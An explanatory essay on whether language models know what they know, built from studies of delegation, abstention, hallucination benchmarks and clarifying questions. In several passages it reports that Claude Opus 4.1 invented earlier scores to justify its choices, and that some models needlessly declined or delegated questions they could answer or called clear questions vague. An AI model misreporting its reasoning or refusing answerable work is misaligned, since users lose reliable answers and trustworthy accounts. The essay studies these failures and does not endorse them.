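They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known item gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen unknown one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On new trivia questions, their largest model scored 0.86. With the same trivia-only training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on filling in a missing word at the end of a passage. P(IK) therefore still separated known from unknown items to some extent on new tasks, but the probabilities were inaccurate there, and mostly too low.

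P(IK), the model's estimate of its chance of being right, also changed with the text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

A model might score well here by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same size and design but were trained on different text. A alone got 650 of the test questions right, and B alone got 826 others right. A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.46 on its own questions and 0.41 on B's. B's average was 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. The predictions therefore contained something specific to each model, but gaps of five and seven percentage points are small given that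 each model got all of its own questions right and all of the other's wrong.

These models were specially trained to predict their own success, and their predictions had no consequences. This leaves open whether ordinary chat models, without such training, use this kind of information when making choices.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to answer that question. It uses two standard question sets. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions, such as when the video game Terraria gained sawmills. The sets differ in both subject and format, so Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Each model first answered 447 GPQA questions and 500 SimpleQA questions as a baseline. The models averaged 48% correct on multiple-choice questions and 23% on short-answer questions.

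In the game, the prompt opens with the record of an invented earlier round of 50 questions. The record shows the model's own answers, but not whether they were right, and whether a teammate got each question right. The model then sees new questions one at a time and either answers or delegates to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. There is no penalty for delegating, so the model does best to answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's. For example, if the teammate gets 40% right and the model has a 45% chance on a question, the model should answer, even though it will probably be wrong.

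A model could do fairly well at this by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between the model's choice and its success in the baseline test, which is the correlation left after controlling for a list of surface cues. For both GPQA and SimpleQA, the list included the length of the question and its share of non-letter characters. For GPQA it also included the scientific field and human ratings of difficulty, and for SimpleQA the topic and the type of answer. Where a model's token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

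### Results for 17 models

Ackerman tested 17 models from six developers, all released between early 2024 and August 2025. Many showed a statistically significant correlation on at least one question set, but few did on all four. The highest correlation was 0.3, which means that success in the baseline test explained at most about 9% of the variation in choices that surface cues had left unexplained. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, although this trend fell just short of significance on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Models did not do clearly better on factual questions than on reasoning questions, which is surprising, since people can often tell at once whether they know a fact.

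Ackerman also compared the choices with the entropy of the model's baseline answer, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is 2 bits if each of four options gets 25%, and about 0.24 bits if one option gets 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between choices and entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that models track their own uncertainty better than their correctness.

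One would expect this difference if the uncertainty itself is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the baseline test, the chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one was between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on the model. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Even with the best possible threshold, a model with that d′ would reach a J of only 0.37, and a phi of 0.37 if it knew half of the items. A partial correlation of 0.3 is not strictly comparable, because it leaves out whatever the surface cues explain, but it looks much less weak against a maximum of 0.37 than against 1. The models' poor results probably come partly from weak evidence about their answers, and not only from poor use of that evidence.

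Lucky guesses partly explain why the evidence is weak. A score of 48% on four-option questions implies that a model knows about 31% of the answers and guesses another 17% correctly, so more than a third of the answers it seems to know may be luck. But guessing hardly ever succeeds on short-answer questions, and Ackerman found no significant difference between the two formats, so luck cannot be the whole explanation.

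The models also relied heavily on surface cues. Together, these cues were often at least as strongly related to whether a model delegated as baseline success or entropy was. Some cues were misleading, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance in the baseline test. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

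The results may also have a mechanical explanation. In the main game, the model chooses between the answers and the delegation symbol in a single step, so a strongly favoured answer might leave little probability for the symbol. To check this, Ackerman ran a version in which some of the successful models first had to choose only whether to answer or delegate. The correlation with entropy weakened but mostly persisted.

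### Delegating too much and too little

A model can lose points by answering questions it should have delegated or by delegating questions it should have answered. Ackerman weighed these errors against each other with the following score, where t is the teammate's accuracy:

bias = (share of questions answered despite a wrong baseline answer) × t − (share of questions delegated despite a right baseline answer) × (1 − t).

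The two products are the average points per question that the model loses through each kind of error. When it answers wrongly, it loses a point that the teammate would have earned with probability t. When it delegates a question it could have answered, it loses the point with probability 1 − t. Suppose the teammate gets 40% right, and out of 100 questions the model answers 30 wrongly and needlessly delegates 10. It loses 12 points (30 × 0.4) through wrong answers and 6 (10 × 0.6) through needless delegation, so its bias is (12 − 6)/100 = 0.06 in favour of answering.

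*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, breaks down the errors of 11 models. Across all four question sets, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too often. Two older Anthropic models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, also delegated too often on the short factual questions. All four therefore failed mainly on known items, which counts against positive introspection. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often, as did GPT-4o on the short factual questions, so they failed mainly on unknown items, which counts against negative introspection.

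But these failures come more from badly set thresholds for answering than from an inability to tell which questions the model would get right. In the interim report, the choices of both Grok 3 and GPT-4o were significantly related to baseline success on all four question sets, after allowing for some surface cues, so each model had some information about what it could answer. Some of Grok 3's explanations show both this information and the badly set threshold. In one game, it delegated a question to a teammate that had got only 5 of the 50 earlier questions right, although its own baseline answer had a probability of 0.74. It then added the answer it would have given, which was the same as its baseline answer.

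Ackerman suspects that the biases come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant, because models in the same family tend to share them. Four OpenAI models showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one combination of model, question set and format. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect. Other errors had less to do with caution. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing its score in the earlier round, which was not in the prompt. It invented a score of 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in others.

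DeepSeek's model had a different problem, which the four cells don't cover. It too often gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly in the baseline test. Models in general gave a different answer from their baseline one on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. A changed answer may well be right on a multiple-choice question, but it is almost always wrong on a short factual question. This helps to explain why eight of the 11 models in the interim report improved their accuracy by choosing which GPQA questions to answer, while only two did so on SimpleQA.

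Misjudging the teammate is probably not the main reason models delegate badly. To check this, Ackerman ran a version without a teammate, in which the model could pass, or answer and gain a point if right and lose a point if wrong. The results were broadly similar, and the interim report found the same general pattern of over- and underconfidence. However, this version was a worse test of self-knowledge, because the model's choices more closely followed its estimate of how hard the question was for people. Asking models how confident they were had the same weakness.

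In the game, a model's self-knowledge helps its team only if the team gets more questions right than its better member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did this on any question set, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Factual benchmarks in 2026

None of these models is still at the frontier, but the models of late 2026 have been tested on factual benchmarks that penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one such benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is effective reliability on a scale from −100 to 100.

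In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic led because its models gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI and xAI did well because their models answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4.

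A year later, scores were much higher. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's new model had the top score, 54, on a revised version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The improvement since 2025 is larger than it looks, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy.

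The published figures are enough to estimate roughly how often each model was right, was wrong or passed. If a is the share of right answers and H is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is H(1 − a), and the net score is 100 × (a − H(1 − a)). Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so a is about 0.59. For the two Claude models, accuracy is published, so the share of wrong answers follows directly from the net score.

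| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025, original questions) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, revised questions) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, revised questions) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but Carbon had the higher net score because it declined far more often. A model can thus do well on net score through either knowledge or restraint. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first on both net score and accuracy but only 15th at avoiding wrong answers. The hallucination rate alone is no better as a measure of self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

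### Abstention in developers' system cards

Developers report similar counts in system cards, the technical documents published with new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of hard factual questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure about 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was about 33.

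Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. If the two models know about the same amount, roughly half of the extra answers were right. Mythos 5 would then have been declining many questions it could have answered, but with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, attempting them all would have scored about the same as abstaining. The totals are also compatible with another explanation, in which Mythos 5.1 has learned some new facts and guesses more often on the rest.

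Error rates alone are even harder to interpret. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes OpenAI's report on an October update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The updated model made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. It may have known less or declined to answer less often, and the rise in errors doesn't show which.

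### Why three counts cannot fill four cells

Counts of right, wrong and declined answers are not enough to fill in the four-cell table without a baseline run. Apart from lucky guesses and slips, right answers belong to items the model knows and wrong answers to items it doesn't, but a declined item could belong to either group.

The three counts still set an upper limit on J. The positive rate cannot be higher than 1, and the negative rate is highest if every declined item was unknown, in which case it equals 1 − H. Therefore

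J ≤ 1 − H.

This limit is useful for models that seldom decline. On the original questions, J was at most 0.12 for Gemini 3 Pro and at most 0.19 for GPT-5.1. It was at most about 0.31 for Fable 5.1 on the revised questions, and at most 0.32 for Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard. Even if these models registered that they did not know an answer, they did not often decline to give one.

The limit is not very informative for a model that declines many questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's J would be 0.89 if it knew none of the answers it withheld, and −0.39 if it knew them all. The second case is hardly credible, since Carbon would then know 95% of the answers on a benchmark where no model gets more than 68% right. If we assume that Carbon could also have got 68% right, its J would be about 0.72. That would be impressive, but nobody has measured how many of the withheld answers Carbon knew.

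Carbon's J would then be more than twice Fable 5.1's, but the two models might be equally good at telling what they know. That depends on how many of the questions Fable declined it could have answered, which the published scores don't show. Carbon's d′ would be about 2.2. If Fable could have answered only 3% of the questions it declined, its d′ would be about 2.1, and the models would differ almost entirely in caution. If it could have answered half of them, its d′ would be about 0.6, and Carbon would have much better self-knowledge.

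To find out, a tester would have to ask the model the declined questions again without the option to decline, preferably several times each. This would mean repeating a little over a third of the benchmark for Carbon and only a tenth for Fable 5.1.

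## When does abstaining not show a lack of knowledge?

Asking a model the questions it declined a second time shows what it knew only if those questions have answers, and many abstention benchmarks consist largely of questions that have none. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, a dog owner says the dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. A model that declines to name a dose has read the question carefully, but it has not shown that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

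### Knowing that nobody could answer

Let p be the statement that a particular dose is right, and U the statement that nobody can work out the dose from what the owner wrote. U implies ¬Kp for every reader, so by the distributivity rule, a reader who knows U can infer that she doesn't know p (KU → K¬Kp). Negative introspection requires K¬Kp, but here the reader derives it from a fact about the question and learns nothing about the limits of her own knowledge. The notation of Wen and colleagues reflects this difference, since answerability, a(x), depends only on the question x, while confidence, c(x, y), also depends on the model's answer y.

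Recognising that a question is unanswerable can take knowledge of the world. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a question about *The Jungle Book* that has different answers for two films. A model can notice the ambiguity only if it knows both films. A model that answers without mentioning the ambiguity may therefore not know one of the films, and there may be nothing wrong with its introspection.

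### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It covers six reasons for abstaining: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model was trained, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers created some of the items with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

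Of the six, only the possibility that the answer has changed since training depends on the model. Someone with today's newspaper can answer such a question, so a model that declines it must take into account when its own training ended. This comes closer to negative introspection than the other five. Models that answered more of the current questions correctly tended to be worse at declining the outdated ones.

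*AbstentionBench* mainly scores models by the share of unanswerable questions they decline. Across 20 models, this score ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made hardly any difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored about the same with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two such models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were developed from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. When given longer to reason, one of the models answered more questions correctly but declined no more of the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it declined fewer.

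Two pairs of models from early 2025 are limited evidence for a general claim, but a newer study also supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the test came from *AbstentionBench*, and the other half used school mathematics problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary quantity removed. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

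The models were also worse at abstaining than 83 people who judged a sample of the questions. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free text that another model classified.

The reasoning models often seem to have noticed the problem. In *AbstentionBench*, their chains of reasoning expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and then carried on. This is a knowing-doing gap, in which a model notices that something is missing but doesn't act on it. The gap is a defect, and a dangerous one if the question is about a dog's medicine, but it is weak evidence about whether these models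 can recognise a complete question whose answer they don't know.

### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities together. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model had to give an answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question lacked a unique answer, or write "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but too hard for it. The questions without a unique answer included philosophical puzzles and mathematics problems with a missing condition. The sound questions included olympiad mathematics and factual questions that normally require a web search, which the models couldn't use. No question had a fixed label of "Model Uncertain", because that label depended on whether the particular model failed to answer the question.

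The researchers scored each label with F1, a measure that combines how many of the right cases a model catches with how often its label is correct. For "Model Uncertain" it reduces to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f),

where r is the share of failed but sound questions that received this label, and f is the share of unanswerable questions that wrongly received it.

Most of the 18 models were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On the factual questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 72% for "Data Uncertain" and 29% for "Model Uncertain". Since the two labels exclude each other, these scores mean that the model correctly labelled only roughly 17% to 24% of its own failures. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B scored 70% and 4%. An evaluation that contained only unanswerable questions would have made both models look fairly self-aware.

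Models also treated their own ignorance as a flaw in the question. One item asked which phrase an editor had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a certain leap day. The question is clear, but models that didn't know the answer often called it vague or unverifiable. Reasoning training sometimes made this worse. On mathematics, the F1 score for "Model Uncertain" was 85% for a large instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and zero for its reasoning counterpart. But GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.5%.

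The design hides failures of positive introspection. Ren and colleagues count a sound question as failed if the model didn't answer it correctly, and this appears to include questions the model declined. A model that wrote "Model Uncertain" for a question it could have answered would then improve its r. When the researchers made models answer every question, accuracy on the factual questions was higher, so some of the abstentions were probably needless. Counting them would require using the results of that run as the baseline for each item.

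### Confidence does not measure answerability

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, a model's confidence in its answer did not detect both questions the model can't answer and questions nobody can, even though a model should be unsure about both. Wagner used up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model, and divided the answerable ones by whether the model got them right.

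For each question he recorded the model's confidence, based on its token probabilities, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. He trained simple classifiers, or probes, to predict from each whether the question was answerable. The probes had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 when trained on confidence and 0.97 to 0.99 when trained on activations. The averages for Google's Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units, show how the two signals differ.

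| | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence is high for questions the model gets right and about equally low for questions it gets wrong and unanswerable questions. The answerability score distinguishes unanswerable questions from the rest but is almost the same for questions the model gets right and wrong. A model that abstained based on the answerability score alone would do very well on a benchmark of unanswerable questions but would still answer nearly all the answerable questions it doesn't know.

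High confidence can also mislead. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model was less uncertain about ambiguous questions than about questions it answered wrongly, apparently because it chose one reading of each ambiguous question and answered that.

The near-perfect score from activations is less impressive than it looks, because another classifier that Wagner trained only on the words in each question, without any language model, reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions came from different sources and often dealt with philosophical topics, so most could be identified by their vocabulary. Kadavath's question, whether the model can answer correctly, also scored well on this dataset for two of the models (0.88 and 0.81). Such a result could easily be mistaken for self-knowledge, but a reader could score similarly by noticing which questions sound philosophical.

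Wagner therefore repeated the experiment with questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Predictions from the words alone scored 0.59. Probes on the activations scored 0.69 to 0.73, while the models' confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, which is close to guessing. So the activations held some information about false premises beyond the questions' vocabulary, but far less than the first experiment suggested. All the models are small, and larger ones may do better.

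Wagner also tried simply prompting a model to point out false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises under an ordinary prompt. Under the sceptical prompt it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions, for instance by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The difference between the two rates, which corresponds to J, is only 0.17. A test with only false premises would have shown the rise from 0 to 74%, but not that the model had mostly become more willing to object. Wagner got a better result by using the probe to choose which questions got the sceptical prompt. The model then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, a difference of 0.28.

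### Adding an "Unknown" option

Abstention can also be misleading when every question has an answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed facts and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. The problems came from FLD, a computer-generated dataset with proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO, a dataset of problems people wrote in ordinary language.

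When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%. The choices were fairly stable, as the models chose "Unknown" in all three further attempts on 66% of the problems they had declined.

The wording of the option made little difference. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had about the same effect. So did the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, an effect they call "abstention inflation".

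The prompts suggest a less surprising explanation. In the version with "Cerulean", only the list of permitted answers had changed. The model was still instructed to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined. If it judged the conclusion to be undetermined, it had no other label for that judgment, and most people would probably have chosen "Cerulean" too.

The same change hardly affected multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average across four datasets, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any of them. Easy questions don't fully explain this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, so after correcting for guessing, it knew about 34% of the answers. It chose "Unknown" for 5.6% of the questions, so it declined less than a tenth of the questions it didn't know the answer to. The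 same model declined 69.4% of the FLD problems. It seems to abstain too little on one test and too much on the other, so neither result alone shows how well it knows its own limits.

### How many of the declined answers did the models know?

The inflation seems to be only partly a failure of positive introspection, in which models decline problems that they can solve. When Ling and colleagues asked again without the "Unknown" option, the models answered 66% of the problems correctly. After correction for guessing, this implies that they knew only about 32% of the answers, though the estimate varied from 5% to 67% between combinations of model and dataset.

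The published averages are enough to roughly reconstruct the four-cell table. The models' 79% accuracy without the extra option implies that they knew about 59% of the answers. They declined 34.5% of the problems and knew the answers to about a third of those. This gives approximately these numbers per 1,000 problems:

| | Answered | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| **Known items** | 480 | 110 |
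| **Unknown items** | 180 | 230 |

The models answered about 81% of what they knew and declined about 56% of what they didn't, so J is just under 0.4. The 110 abstentions on known items count against positive introspection, but they are less than a fifth of those items, and most abstentions fell on items the models didn't know. Accuracy shows the same pattern without any correction for guessing. The models got about 91% right on the problems they chose to answer, and 66% on the declined ones when they had to answer them.

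GPT-5.4-nano behaved quite sensibly in declining 69.4% of the problems on FLD. Ling and colleagues describe this result as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model had answered 61.9% correctly when it didn't have the option to decline. But the problems were true/false, so a score of 61.9% implies that it knew only about 24% of the answers, if it guessed the rest. When it had to answer the problems it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically no better than chance.

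They treat the 32% figure as a lower bound on the share of needless abstentions, but it may well be too high. The second attempt continued the earlier conversation instead of starting a fresh baseline run. The new message told the model that it should pay more attention, that it could reason the problem out, and that it should overcome its limits. This revealed that an answer existed and gave the model a second chance to find it. Some of the right answers may come from this extra work rather than from what the model knew when it declined.

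Ling and colleagues used versions of the models that a partner company ran on its own computers, and they report that these performed very differently from the public versions. Their results are therefore evidence about the effect, but not about what a user of the public GPT-5.4-nano would see.

### "I don't know" and "it does not follow"

Both source datasets have three labels, including "Unknown" for problems where the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. The researchers removed these problems from the main experiment, but the models had no information about this. An "Unknown" answer may therefore have meant that the facts didn't settle the conclusion, rather than that the model didn't know the answer.

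The models' own explanations fit this reading. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had abstained because a problem was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers regard this as a gap in introspection, since the models could solve many of the problems. But if a model has failed to find a proof and concluded that there isn't one, its explanation matches what it concluded. It is wrong about what it knows only because it is wrong about the problem.

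In a published example from FLD, the conclusion was that Kendra is presidential. Without the option to answer "Unknown", GPT-5.4-nano chained five facts together and found the proof. With the option, it found that none of the facts directly stated a condition it needed, and chose "Unknown" without trying to derive that condition. The option seems to have made it stop searching earlier. This is a serious flaw in a reasoner, but it is not a case of the model knowing the answer and failing to recognise it.

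The models could also tell the two kinds of problem apart to some extent. They chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct label and 34.5% of the time when it wasn't. This difference mostly measures their ability to recognise whether a conclusion follows.

### Evidence from reasoning and from layers

The case for a failure of positive introspection would be much stronger if models wrote out a correct proof and then chose "Unknown". To look for this, Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to classify each chain of reasoning as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or doing neither. This classifier failed to recover the right label from 34.4% of the chains written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of those written with it. Accuracy fell by far more than this 2.6-point difference, which suggests that the option mainly changed the final answer and left the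 reasoning largely intact.

But on the declined problems, the judge read the right label from 40.6% of the chains and the opposite label from 37.4%. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that this is indistinguishable from an even split, so the chains don't show that the models had found the right answers.

One of their examples also casts doubt on the judge. The conclusion was that Jack is an iPhone, and the right label was "False". GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain", and its reasoning was that nothing in the facts forces Jack to be an iPhone. The judge classified this reasoning as a contradiction, which the researchers accepted as agreement with "False". But the reasoning was only that the conclusion doesn't follow, and the correct label for that is "Uncertain". It never showed that Jack can't be an iPhone, as "False" requires. The model's final answer therefore agreed with its reasoning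 rather than overriding it.

The other evidence comes from the activations inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at any layer of a language model into the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. When the prompt included the extra option, the probability of "UNKNOWN" relative to the other labels rose sharply in the last eight of the 33 layers. The rise was largest in the instruction-tuned version, smaller in the version without instruction tuning, and very small in a version that had received only reinforcement learning.

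Ling and colleagues interpret this as late layers overriding a correct answer that the middle layers still hold. But they didn't measure whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer, and they describe a direct test as the natural next step. Their comparison prompt also never mentioned "UNKNOWN", so the word's probability should rise when another prompt offers it as an answer. We would need to know whether the probability of an equally new but irrelevant label rises in the same layers. For now, the results show where the model prepares to output "UNKNOWN", but not that it had the right answer beforehand.

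### Controls for an abstention test

A test of introspection should contain only questions with settled answers, and testers should report any results on unanswerable questions separately. A combined score can hide a model's failure to recognise what it does not know. In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 unanswerable questions and 500 answerable ones, of which a model knows 300. The model declines all the unanswerable questions and answers the rest. It has declined 500 of the 700 questions it should have declined and none that it should have answered, so its F1 is 0.83. However, its J on the answerable questions is zero, because it answered all of them whether or not it knew the answer.

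The prompt has to define what abstaining means. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two instructions, one to abstain if unsure and the other to abstain if none of the choices is correct. Only an abstention under the first should count as an admission of ignorance. It is safer to offer both "I don't know the answer" and "This question has no definite answer" as options, much as Ren and colleagues did. If a model chooses the second for a question that has a definite answer, the tester can record that the model misjudged the question and leave the response out of the four cells.

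A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" is a useful control as long as nothing else in the prompt suggests choosing it to avoid answering, so the instructions would have to ask only whether the conclusion is true or false. If models still chose "Cerulean" for a third of the problems, that would be strong evidence that the mere presence of another option causes abstention.

The baseline run should use a new conversation and the same instructions, except for the option to abstain. If one run encourages the model to think harder, the other should too. Open-ended questions are better than true/false ones. A tester who has to use true/false questions can reverse the statement in some repetitions, so that a habit of saying "true" doesn't look like knowledge.

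Finally, testers should check how well the wording of the questions predicts which ones a model declines. Wagner's classifier of question words is an easy way to do this. If it predicts the model's choices as well as the baseline results do, the choices may depend on surface cues alone. Testers can reduce these cues by keeping the form of the question fixed and changing only the name, as in questions about the capitals of different countries. Length and topic then can't predict the choices, but a rare name still might, so the names in the known and unknown items should also be equally familiar.

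## Do models ask when a question leaves something out?

When a user leaves something out, a model can ask what they meant. If someone asks who played Annie, even a model that knows the casts of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films can't tell which answer the user wants, because a different actress played her in each. But if the user asks about the 1982 film and the model doesn't know its cast, asking them to clarify wouldn't help.

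Nobody could answer a question that leaves out necessary information, so a model can notice the gap without knowing anything about its own limits. Asking for the missing information is therefore mainly evidence that the model has noticed the ambiguity and is willing to act on it.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels questions as ambiguous or unambiguous and includes several specific rewrites of each ambiguous one. The sample contained 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

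Su and Cardie gave the models each question to answer and, in a separate prompt, asked them to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked whether each reply from the answering test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but the models almost never raised it when asked to answer. Answer rates were typically above 95%. Without passages, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of them, but it also asked on 5.4% of the unambiguous questions, so it did not ask more often when a question was labelled ambiguous. With passages, the average rate of asking for clarification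 on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models detect when a question is ambiguous but don't show it. They suggest that models learn not to express uncertainty because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful.

### How much did the models know?

The models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition rates less impressive. J accounts for this by combining the share of ambiguous questions that a model recognised as ambiguous with the share of unambiguous questions that it recognised as unambiguous.

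| | Ambiguous recognised | Unambiguous recognised | J | J with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 0.02 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o recognised more of the ambiguous questions than any other model, but it also called 62% of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed mainly in how readily they said "ambiguous", with GPT-4 much less inclined to say it. They were about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart, with d′ values of 0.55 and 0.53. Qwen2.5-14B recognised 70% of the ambiguous questions but could barely tell them from the unambiguous ones.

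The judging prompt probably encouraged this. It defined a question as ambiguous if, among other things, it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of many ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 labeled 52% of the specific rewrites ambiguous, although they were meant to have only one reading.

However, labeling errors may make the models look worse than they are. *What Is a Clarification?* reports that AmbigQA's annotations are often incomplete or noisy, and a model loses points when it detects a real ambiguity that the annotators missed. Qwen2.5-14B's judgments are compatible with this, as it classified 70% of the questions labeled ambiguous as ambiguous, 68% of those labeled unambiguous and 49% of the rewrites. It may have detected ambiguities missing from the labels, or it may only have responded to the more detailed wording of the rewrites.

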